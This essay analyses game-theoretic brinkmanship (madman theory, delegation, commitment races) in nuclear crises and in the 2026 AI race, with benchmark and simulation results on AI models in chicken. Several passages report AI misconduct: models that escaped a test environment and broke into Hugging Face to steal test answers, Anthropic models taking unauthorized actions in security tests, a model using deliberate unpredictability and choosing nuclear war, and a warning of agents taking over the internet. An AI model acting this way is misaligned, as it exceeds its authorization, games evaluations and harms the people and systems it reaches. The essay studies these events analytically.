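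Seitz and Talmadge chose famous cases, most of them failures, and may have missed successes in which opponents gave way early and quietly. Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people are told. In the five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) found that perceived madness brings limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. The results support the madman theory more clearly than most earlier research, but they also show that perceived madness significantly hurts leaders at home, which can cancel the advantage abroad.

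These findings can be reconciled with the historical cases. Survey experiments can describe a leader as mad and measure how people respond to that impression, whereas Nixon and Khrushchev had to create it through secret alerts, missile movements and performances at dinner. McManus's later work also supports part of the madman theory. According to CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a business school's summary of a talk on her research, perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong.

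Voters value competence and don't want a president who might be crazy, so a leader who seems reckless can lose support at home. A foreign opponent who sees this happening may expect the threat to collapse and decide to wait. In 1973 Nixon said privately that Americans would never have a madman as president because their system throws such people out. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* gives this as a key reason why he hid his madman strategy from the public. That secrecy also made the 1969 alert hard for the Soviets to understand.

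McManus cites psychology experiments by Marwan Sinaceur and others in which anger and emotional inconsistency helped negotiators win concessions. But the negotiators could lose only a deal, and their opponents had little reason to fear what an angry negotiator would do with the concessions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether volatility can frighten people than about whether people will yield when a disaster is possible and the other side may keep making demands.

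### Does it help to announce the strategy?

Donald Trump has been unusually open about wanting to seem unpredictable. In 2017, during talks over a trade agreement with South Korea, he reportedly told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, not to give the Koreans a 30-day deadline but to tell them that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute." In April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that game theorists call the approach "strategic uncertainty."

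Leaders who explain that their recklessness is a tactic weaken it. If a driver says he is acting crazy to make others swerve, they know he is thinking about the consequences and can expect him to swerve if the danger becomes serious enough. Admitting the tactic doesn't matter if he has thrown away the steering wheel, because the car still can't turn. Kellogg Insight's *Is an unpredictable leader good for national security* contrasts Nixon's faith in unpredictability with Schelling's view that a reputation for consistent behavior deters more effectively.

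Trump's opponents soon had evidence that he did weigh costs. After markets fell in April 2025, he paused many of the new tariffs for 90 days before reaching any deals. In May the United States temporarily cut its tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without receiving specific, substantive concessions. Some people on Wall Street began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

In response to the tariffs, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers, and Britain made limited concessions in a trade deal. Seitz and Talmadge attribute such successes mainly to America's economic strength and expect the approach to fail against stronger partners such as China. Their explanation is plausible, but these cases can't confirm it because nobody can observe what a calmer president making the same demands would have won. Responsible Statecraft argues that critics who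 see no value in the madman strategy overstate their case, but that its flaws will severely limit what Trump can achieve.

Trump also had trouble assuring other countries that conceding would end his pressure. In 2018 he withdrew from an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program even though inspectors had certified that Iran was complying, which gave Iran little reason to expect a new agreement to last. Canada renegotiated its trade agreement with the United States at his demand during his first term, but he reopened the issue in his second. He has justified his pressure on Canada at different times by citing defense spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, so even a Canadian government that wanted to yield would struggle to know what to offer.

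Latham adds that unpredictability loses its force once people expect it. He argues that Nixon could hope to seem dangerous because the American government normally seemed orderly, messages travelled slowly through diplomats, and Soviet leaders were cautious. Trump's threats, by contrast, appear online and attract mockery and analysis within minutes. His threats over Greenland strained relations within NATO but failed to secure compliance. Latham sees value in limited uncertainty with a clear purpose, such as America's long-standing refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan.

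### From nuclear threats to AI

Leaders who threaten nuclear war have to persuade others that they would do something ruinous without any ordinary reason to do it. An AI developer has an obvious reason to race, because more capable systems bring customers, investment and influence, so rivals can believe it will continue even if it doesn't seem mad. They can also watch it build data centers and release models, while Soviet officials had to guess what a few changes in American forces meant. Nixon and Khrushchev failed to send believable signals, but that difficulty should matter less in AI.

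Assurance that yielding will end the danger should matter more with AI than it did over Berlin. Khrushchev had no reason to fire missiles after winning the city, so the danger from his threat would have ended if the West had yielded. A developer whose rival pauses still has strong commercial reasons to continue, and continuing might cause the disaster. A leader's willingness to risk nuclear war over a city is little evidence of how he would govern it afterwards, but a developer's willingness to cut corners on safety suggests to its rival that its AI will be dangerous even if it has no competitor.

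McManus's distinction between limited and unlimited madness implies that a developer would have the best chance of winning a concession if its rivals thought it would take almost any risk to avoid losing the race but would become careful once it was safely ahead. That impression is hard to give over several years of continuous development, because rivals can see how the developer treats safety whenever it has a lead.

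The history may also understate how readily a frightened rival would yield. Targets could survive most of the disputes in McManus's data, so resisting a supposed madman was often a reasonable gamble. A developer convinced that a mutual race would probably kill everyone has much more to lose by resisting. But a reckless rival can exploit that fear only if pausing would make the frightened developer safer, and backing down usually does that more clearly in a nuclear crisis than in a race to build AI.

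## Does handing the decision to a risk-tolerant person or machine help?

A developer that fears disaster may be unable to pass for reckless, but it can put someone in charge who fears disaster less. This is strategic delegation, in which a principal gives a decision to an agent with different preferences to change what rivals do. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained two ways an agent can bargain harder than the principal. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change, and let the other side see this. For example, a messenger may travel so far that nobody can send new orders before time runs out. The principal can also choose an agent with its own reasons to be tough. A motorist who threatens to sue after an accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats or nobody will believe it after the next accident.

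### Managers and national leaders

In the 1980s economists applied this idea to company managers. In *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), John Vickers showed that a firm can earn more profit if its manager aims at something other than profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd modeled owners who choose how much to reward managers for sales as well as profit.

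Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product. Each unit sold lowers the price by 1, and the keenest buyer would pay 12 more than a unit costs to make. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 4 units. If A's owner publicly gives its manager a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, the manager makes 6 units, and B's best response is to cut back to 3.

| | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
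| Neither manager has a sales bonus | 16 | 16 |
| Only A's manager has one | 18 | 9 |
| Both have one | 11.5 | 11.5 |

In the last row, each owner pays a bonus of 2.4 a unit, which is the best choice given the other's bonus. Both firms earn less than if neither had delegated, but neither owner wants to be the only one without an aggressive manager, so delegating is a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, two aggressive agents cause a disaster, which is worse than yielding.

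Fershtman and Judd also found that the result reverses when firms with slightly different products compete on price. If one firm cuts its price, the other's best response is to cut its own, so owners prefer managers who care less about sales, and both firms earn more. An aggressive agent therefore helps only if the rival responds by backing off. Two developers in a stag hunt would do better to appoint people known to prefer a joint pause.

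In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli ask what kind of leader a country should want when it might go to war. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A leader with a bias above 1 is keener on war than the country as a whole.

Suppose, in their model, that two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 30 from the loser. A country loses 10 on average by fighting, so an unbiased leader wants peace. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the average gain of 15 double and values the same war at 2 × 15 − 15 − 10, or +5. That leader would attack unless the other country paid at least 2.5, and an unbiased leader on the other side would pay up to 10 to avoid war. The country with the biased leader therefore profits without fighting,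 provided a treaty binds it to keep the peace after it is paid. If both countries choose leaders with a bias of 2, both leaders prefer war to peace, no payment can prevent it, and each country loses 10 on average.

Jackson and Morelli show that at least one country will choose a biased leader when such payments are possible, but that without them citizens prefer a leader who shares their view of the costs. War can also result if countries choose their leaders before they know how strong the opponent will be. In an extension with long-serving leaders, *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* reports that a country able to choose its leader always chooses one biased towards war, and that war sometimes comes only after a long delay.

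### Delegation in the game of chicken

Suppose A's board has the payoffs in the original table but appoints a chief executive for whom a mutual race is worth −0.5 instead of −10. Yielding would give her −1, so she races whatever B does. If B knows this, it pauses, which gives A's board 1 and B −1. If B's board has appointed someone similar, both companies race and each board gets −10, although neither chief executive regrets racing.

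The board needs to hand the decision to someone who will not yield at all, because someone who is merely risk-tolerant helps only if choosing them changes which side everyone expects to yield.

B also has to know about the appointment and believe it will last. Suppose A's chief executive is racing, and B considers racing too in the hope that A's board will overrule her. B gets 1 if the board does so and −10 if it doesn't, compared with −1 for yielding. Racing is worthwhile for B only if the chance of a reversal is above 9/11, or about 82%, so delegation can work even if B thinks the board will probably overrule her. But a board that can easily step in has a strong reason to do so, because pausing would give it −1 instead of −10. If B knows this, it will race. A secret power to overrule the chief executive would protect A from disaster, but only as long as B didn't suspect it existed.

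Winning can also hurt the principal. In the table, a lone racer is safe, but an executive who hardly minds disaster may be careless even without a competitor. If she ran a 10% risk of disaster while racing alone, A's board would average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1, the same as in the mixed equilibrium without delegation. At any higher risk, the board would be worse off delegating, even if the agent made B yield every time.

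### Founders, boards, investors and officials

A founder with voting control resembles Schelling's agent with fixed instructions. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, which anyone can check in the company's filings. Rivals know that other shareholders can't vote him out if he wants to race.

Most chief executives answer to a board that can dismiss them, which should weaken their commitments. But a board can have less power in practice than it has formally. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A rival that had counted on the board to restrain the company would have been wrong.

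Investors and founders may also have something like Jackson and Morelli's political bias. Someone who owns a tenth of a company receives a tenth of what it wins but suffers only one person's share of a worldwide disaster. Such an owner may want to race when the public would not, even if both agree about the risk.

Government officials are usually weaker delegates because the leader who appointed them can replace them. Leaders also appoint them for several reasons. Malis (2024) argues that choosing advisers involves tradeoffs between deterring foreign aggression, getting accurate advice and winning approval at home. In data on defense and foreign ministers from many countries, leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as those from hawkish parties to choose independents or members of other parties. A president who appoints someone eager to race on AI may want to frighten a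 rival, or may just agree with the appointee.

Strictly speaking, delegation means that a principal chooses an agent because of the effect on rivals. Ordinary selection can also put a risk-tolerant person in charge. People who think disaster is unlikely are more willing to found AI companies, and investors may prefer founders who promise to move fast. A founder may ask for voting control simply to avoid being dismissed. Evidence of strategic intent could be, for example, a record of a board choosing a chief executive because competitors would believe he would never stop. Such evidence is missing for AI companies. It is also missing for government officials, since a government's wish to win the race explains their appointments equally well.

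A rival deciding whether to yield cares mainly about who is in charge, but the board's reasons for the appointment affect how much the rival can learn from it. A board that wanted to make rivals yield would publicize its choice and make it hard to undo. If the board had simply hired an optimist, it might change course when the evidence of danger grew.

### Automated nuclear threats

A machine could be an even firmer delegate than a person, because the harm a nuclear war would do won't stop it unless someone has programmed it to take that harm into account. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once officials had switched it on, its sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the system detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker, who made the final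 decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether taking the launch decision away from a human would make a nuclear threat more believable. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. All participants first read a vague version of this warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

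Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public saw only one of the explicit threats, while the MPs saw both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs |
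|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Higher | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Unwillingness to defy the threat | Higher | Not significant | Up 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Higher | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

In the first public sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% when Putin controlled the threat. The 2023 wording stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later experiments dropped that sentence because a real system might allow an override.

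MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to use nuclear weapons whether a person or a machine controlled them (38.5% and 39.1%), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If the first explanation is right, automating a threat can win concessions by making the target less sure of how likely an attack is, even if the target's estimate of that likelihood stays the same.

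Most of the effect on MPs came from making the threat explicit. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised their unwillingness to defy Russia by 0.39 points, and automating the threat brought the total increase to 0.56. Explicit threats of either kind also worked against Russia by making the public more hostile to it and more willing to spend on defense.

Automation therefore made the threat more credible only to members of the public, and only in a scenario where the threat was explicit and intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine was on. A real government would rarely be so sure about a rival's software. Outsiders would have similar doubts about an AI company that said it had automated its decision to race, because they would find it hard to check that nobody could switch the system off.

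### What AI models do in chicken

If developers or governments let AI models advise them or act for them, the models' tendencies can affect the outcome. *GT-HarmBench* includes 379 chicken scenarios, most of them about high-stakes risks, and 490 based on the prisoner's dilemma. In the main test, the same model advised both sides. The table shows how often its two recommendations led to the highest total payoff, which in chicken usually requires both sides to back off.

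| Model | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 2% |
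| Qwen3 30B | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 27% |

The average cooperation rate was 77% in chicken and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma. The contrast was clearest in DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which nearly always backed off in chicken but seldom cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is survivable. A model that reliably backs off is a poor choice of delegate for winning at chicken. With the standard payoffs, a rival would race if it thought the model was less than 10% likely to race.

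It was also easy to make the models less cautious. In a separate test on six models, the prompt described either a binding contract or an exchange of messages between the two sides. The models often recommended going straight when told that the other side would swerve. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Going straight is a sensible response to a rival that will swerve, but the models gave both sides the same advice.

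Models in the benchmark only recommended a single action to someone else. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers for up to 40 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action from a list running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

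Gemini 3 Flash came closest to Nixon's madman. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, against 72–75% for the other two models, and it described unpredictability as a tool in its written reasoning. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. It won 4 of its 12 games against other models, while GPT-5.2 won 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 won 8. Claude reliably did what it announced when stakes were low, but usually went further once nuclear weapons were involved. Its opponents could see its record but didn't adjust.

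Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and only 18% of the time after actual nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. If both sides hand the decision to models like these, they can avoid disaster only if neither pushes the other too far.

GPT-5.2's behavior depended on whether the game had a deadline. It won none of its 4 open-ended games against other models, because opponents learned to predict its restraint. With a deadline, it won 6 of 8 games, sometimes by attacking opponents that still predicted restraint. A principal who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged how this delegate would act under a deadline.

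GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each avoided a crash in 91% of the chicken scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*. The rules probably explain much of the difference from Payne's simulation. In *GT-HarmBench*, models made one decision and were told explicitly how bad a crash would be. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so models had a reason to keep escalating. The profile of one of the two leaders also described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. With only 21 games, the simulation's win rates are weak evidence about which style of play is best.

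All of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were no longer available when the benchmark's creators repeated their tests, and Payne noted that newer versions might behave differently. The results still show that a model's behavior in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Delegating the decision to a model can't make a rival back down if nobody can predict whether the model will stand firm.

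### Hurrying to commit

More capable AI systems might make commitments on their own. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries about agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to believable threats. When two of these agents meet, the first to commit can dictate terms, so each wants to commit as early as possible, before it has had time to think.

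If agents can predict each other by reasoning or by examining each other's code, which one commits "first" depends on whether one learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on which commits earlier in time. An agent might therefore avoid thinking about its rival until it has committed, even though knowing more would help it choose better.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Both count a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use slightly different formulas to calculate fair shares. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into all-out war even though neither wanted to exploit the other.

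One objection is that systems clever enough to make such commitments would see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that they would face the pressure to commit early before they were wise enough to handle it. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he points out that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system could alter its own code. He adds that he is not certain the problem is big.

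One reader answered that commitment races occur only if agents reward whoever commits first. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one commits to taking $6 when $5 would be fair. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the first person gets less than $5 on average. The same method works in chicken. If B races slightly more than 1 time in 11 against a rival that has committed to racing, the rival averages less than the 0 it would get from a joint pause. But if the rival commits anyway, B averages about −1.8 instead of the −1 it would get by pausing, and making the policy believable requires accepting a real chance of disaster. The policy is also a commitment itself, and it fails if the two sides disagree about what is fair, as in Kokotajlo's example.

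Another reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Another proposal is that every commitment become binding only after a fixed period, so that each side can withdraw if the two conflict. The delay makes a crash less likely, but it also gives a rival time to hold out, which makes the commitment less useful for winning.

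## Have AI companies and governments tried to look reckless, and did rivals yield?

AI companies and governments often sound ready to race at any cost. But a statement works as a threat in chicken only if it tells a rival that the speaker will keep going whatever the rival does. Four messages are easy to confuse, and they give a rival different reasons to act:

- "We will race whatever happens." This is the threat in chicken, and a rival has reason to pause if it believes it.
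- "We will slow down only if others do." In the original table, a rival that believes this gets 0 by pausing, as long as the speaker can see its pause, instead of the −1 it gets by yielding to a threat. That is a stronger reason to pause.
- "The risk is low." A speaker who means this will race, and a rival that fears disaster may give way. But a rival that comes to agree will race too.
- "Our rival is reckless." People usually say this to justify their own racing or to ask for regulation. In chicken, a company that believed it would yield.

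### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised the policy it uses to test its models for severe risks and guard against them. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, as saying that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". They also quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who thought the company was admitting that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

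The full *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed such a system. It could then relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

This is a version of the second message, applied to safeguards instead of speed. It might slightly discourage a rival from cutting corners, since OpenAI could follow part of the way. But the clause also promised that OpenAI would remain more careful than its competitors, which a company trying to frighten them would be unlikely to do. The clause was public, easy to write and easy to change. There is no public sign that any rival slowed down because of it. When OpenAI's Astra model approached the policy's highest risk level, "Critical", in August 2026, the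 company added safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its main reason, given in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

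Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. It said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build alone.

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing while a careless rival continues would make the world less safe than if both raced. If so, the game is not chicken, because yielding is worse than a mutual race. A competitor that tried to make Anthropic pause by looking reckless would then give it a reason to continue.

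Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead but cannot yet make a strong case that its model is safe, or if every competitor at the frontier can make such a case and Anthropic cannot. A game of chicken would be decided in a close race with at least one careless competitor, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation.

Anthropic took back its statement that it would swerve in that situation, but it did not commit itself to racing either. The news site Semafor quoted a board member who described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The policy is also easy to revise. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 2026, and the last still contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

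In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a believable sign that the company took the danger seriously, and could have pushed governments to act. Other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, might now weaken their own.

But they also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and a later version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so might force a pause. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and concluded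 that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep.

A rival that had read the footnote would have learned little new in February. No competitor is publicly known to have yielded afterwards, and Anthropic's stated reasons explain the change without assuming it was trying to intimidate rivals.

### Executives who dismiss the danger or spend heavily

Some people in the industry have rejected the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." Others worry about different dangers. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that openly available models help people defend against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg presented widely shared "personal superintelligence" as protection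 against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

These are versions of the third message. If they are sincere, rivals can infer that the speaker will probably keep going, but not that he would accept a disaster. They also suit the speakers' businesses. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to most of the companies in the race.

Executives' promises to spend heavily sound closer to a threat. Sam Altman told an audience at Stanford in 2024 that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it was on course to create far more value and could pay its bills. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

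Rivals can see data centers going up, and the money is hard to recover, but building one doesn't commit a company to training more dangerous models. It can pause that training and use the computers to serve customers with the models it already has. Zuckerberg was also talking about the risk of losing money, which investors bear, and the hope of profit is enough to explain the spending. Competitors responded by building more data centers of their own.

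Anthropic's staff have unintentionally done more than these executives to make their company look willing to accept a high chance of disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that his colleagues understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

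A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would race despite a serious risk. But Coxon was urging researchers to demand different conditions, and Marks's explanation was the fourth message, that each company continues because it distrusts the others.

### Washington and Beijing

American officials have come closest to saying that they will race no matter what happens. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That July, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

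Chinese officials could hear all this, but so could American voters and companies, and slogans are easy to issue. Under the same plan, federal agencies were to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. In the summer of 2026 the administration also held back leading American companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

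These measures limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from training new ones. Even so, a government that withdraws its own country's best products over security fears looks less like one that would never stop. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, although they publicly resisted regulation for fear of losing ground to China.

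In its official texts, China states its ambition to lead in AI but also warns of the dangers, and it does not claim to be indifferent to disaster. The government's 2017 development plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In 2024, a national standards committee went further, publishing a safety framework that listed the risk that AI might try to seize control from humans.

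Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have slowed down because the other seemed determined. By July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 had matched the best American systems, and its developer had released its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can now download and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. The release is therefore one of the few irreversible steps any competitor has taken, though it does not commit the developer to building a more dangerous model next.

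Americans responded by calling for tighter controls. That same month, Dario Amodei asked for stricter limits on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers also feared China would take the lead if they alone slowed down. According to Semafor, Amodei had argued since January that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

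The two governments have taken one cooperative step. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each side avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but it would not require either to slow down.

### The industry asks for a brake

While governments talked about winning, the leading American companies increasingly sent the second message. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined it. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide. That month, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the government should be able to block any company from releasing dangerous models.

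On July 21 OpenAI disclosed an accident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a test.

A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause.

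Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Axios reported that he wanted the government, not any one company, to decide to slow down. A leader trying to seem unstoppable would not ask the government to create a way to slow companies down.

Amodei went further on September 12, when he published his call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, he wrote, and within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

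1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. The other two depend on what others do.

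Competitors' replies were quick and friendly. Altman called the commitment on evaluators a great idea and added, "we will do the same" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that it had begun working with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company publicly following another, and the step it followed was a cautious one. Anthropic's example may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had already brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face incident, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of industry commitments, had since encouraged similar access. Giving evaluators access is also a much smaller concession than giving up a lead.

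Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" worked like a moat, protecting the companies already there. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, so Amodei's request is imperfect evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss for the sake of safety.

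In November Amodei clarified that he did not mean a full stop, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, however good an example Anthropic sets on safety.

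### Did OpenAI blink first?

One event in 2026 looks like the end of a game of chicken. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the pause as OpenAI giving way.

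In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring its models took extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models were using.

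But OpenAI does not seem to have been reacting to Anthropic. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it was already delaying Astra on August 7, a week before Anthropic's announcement. Earlier that week its staff had told a security conference that they were slowing down testing.

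OpenAI may have had other motives. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that without a pause, more researchers would have left too.

Anthropic was not holding firm either. On September 1 it disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, September 1, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) compared the two pauses and suggested that the companies were now competing to look more concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

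The dates suggest that the pauses overlapped, with the two leading developers both holding back some training in August, although neither had yet fully disclosed to the public what it was doing. Each pause followed the company's own accident, so neither company was matching the other or yielding to it. An agreement in which each slows down only if the other does would need much faster and fuller disclosure than these companies gave.

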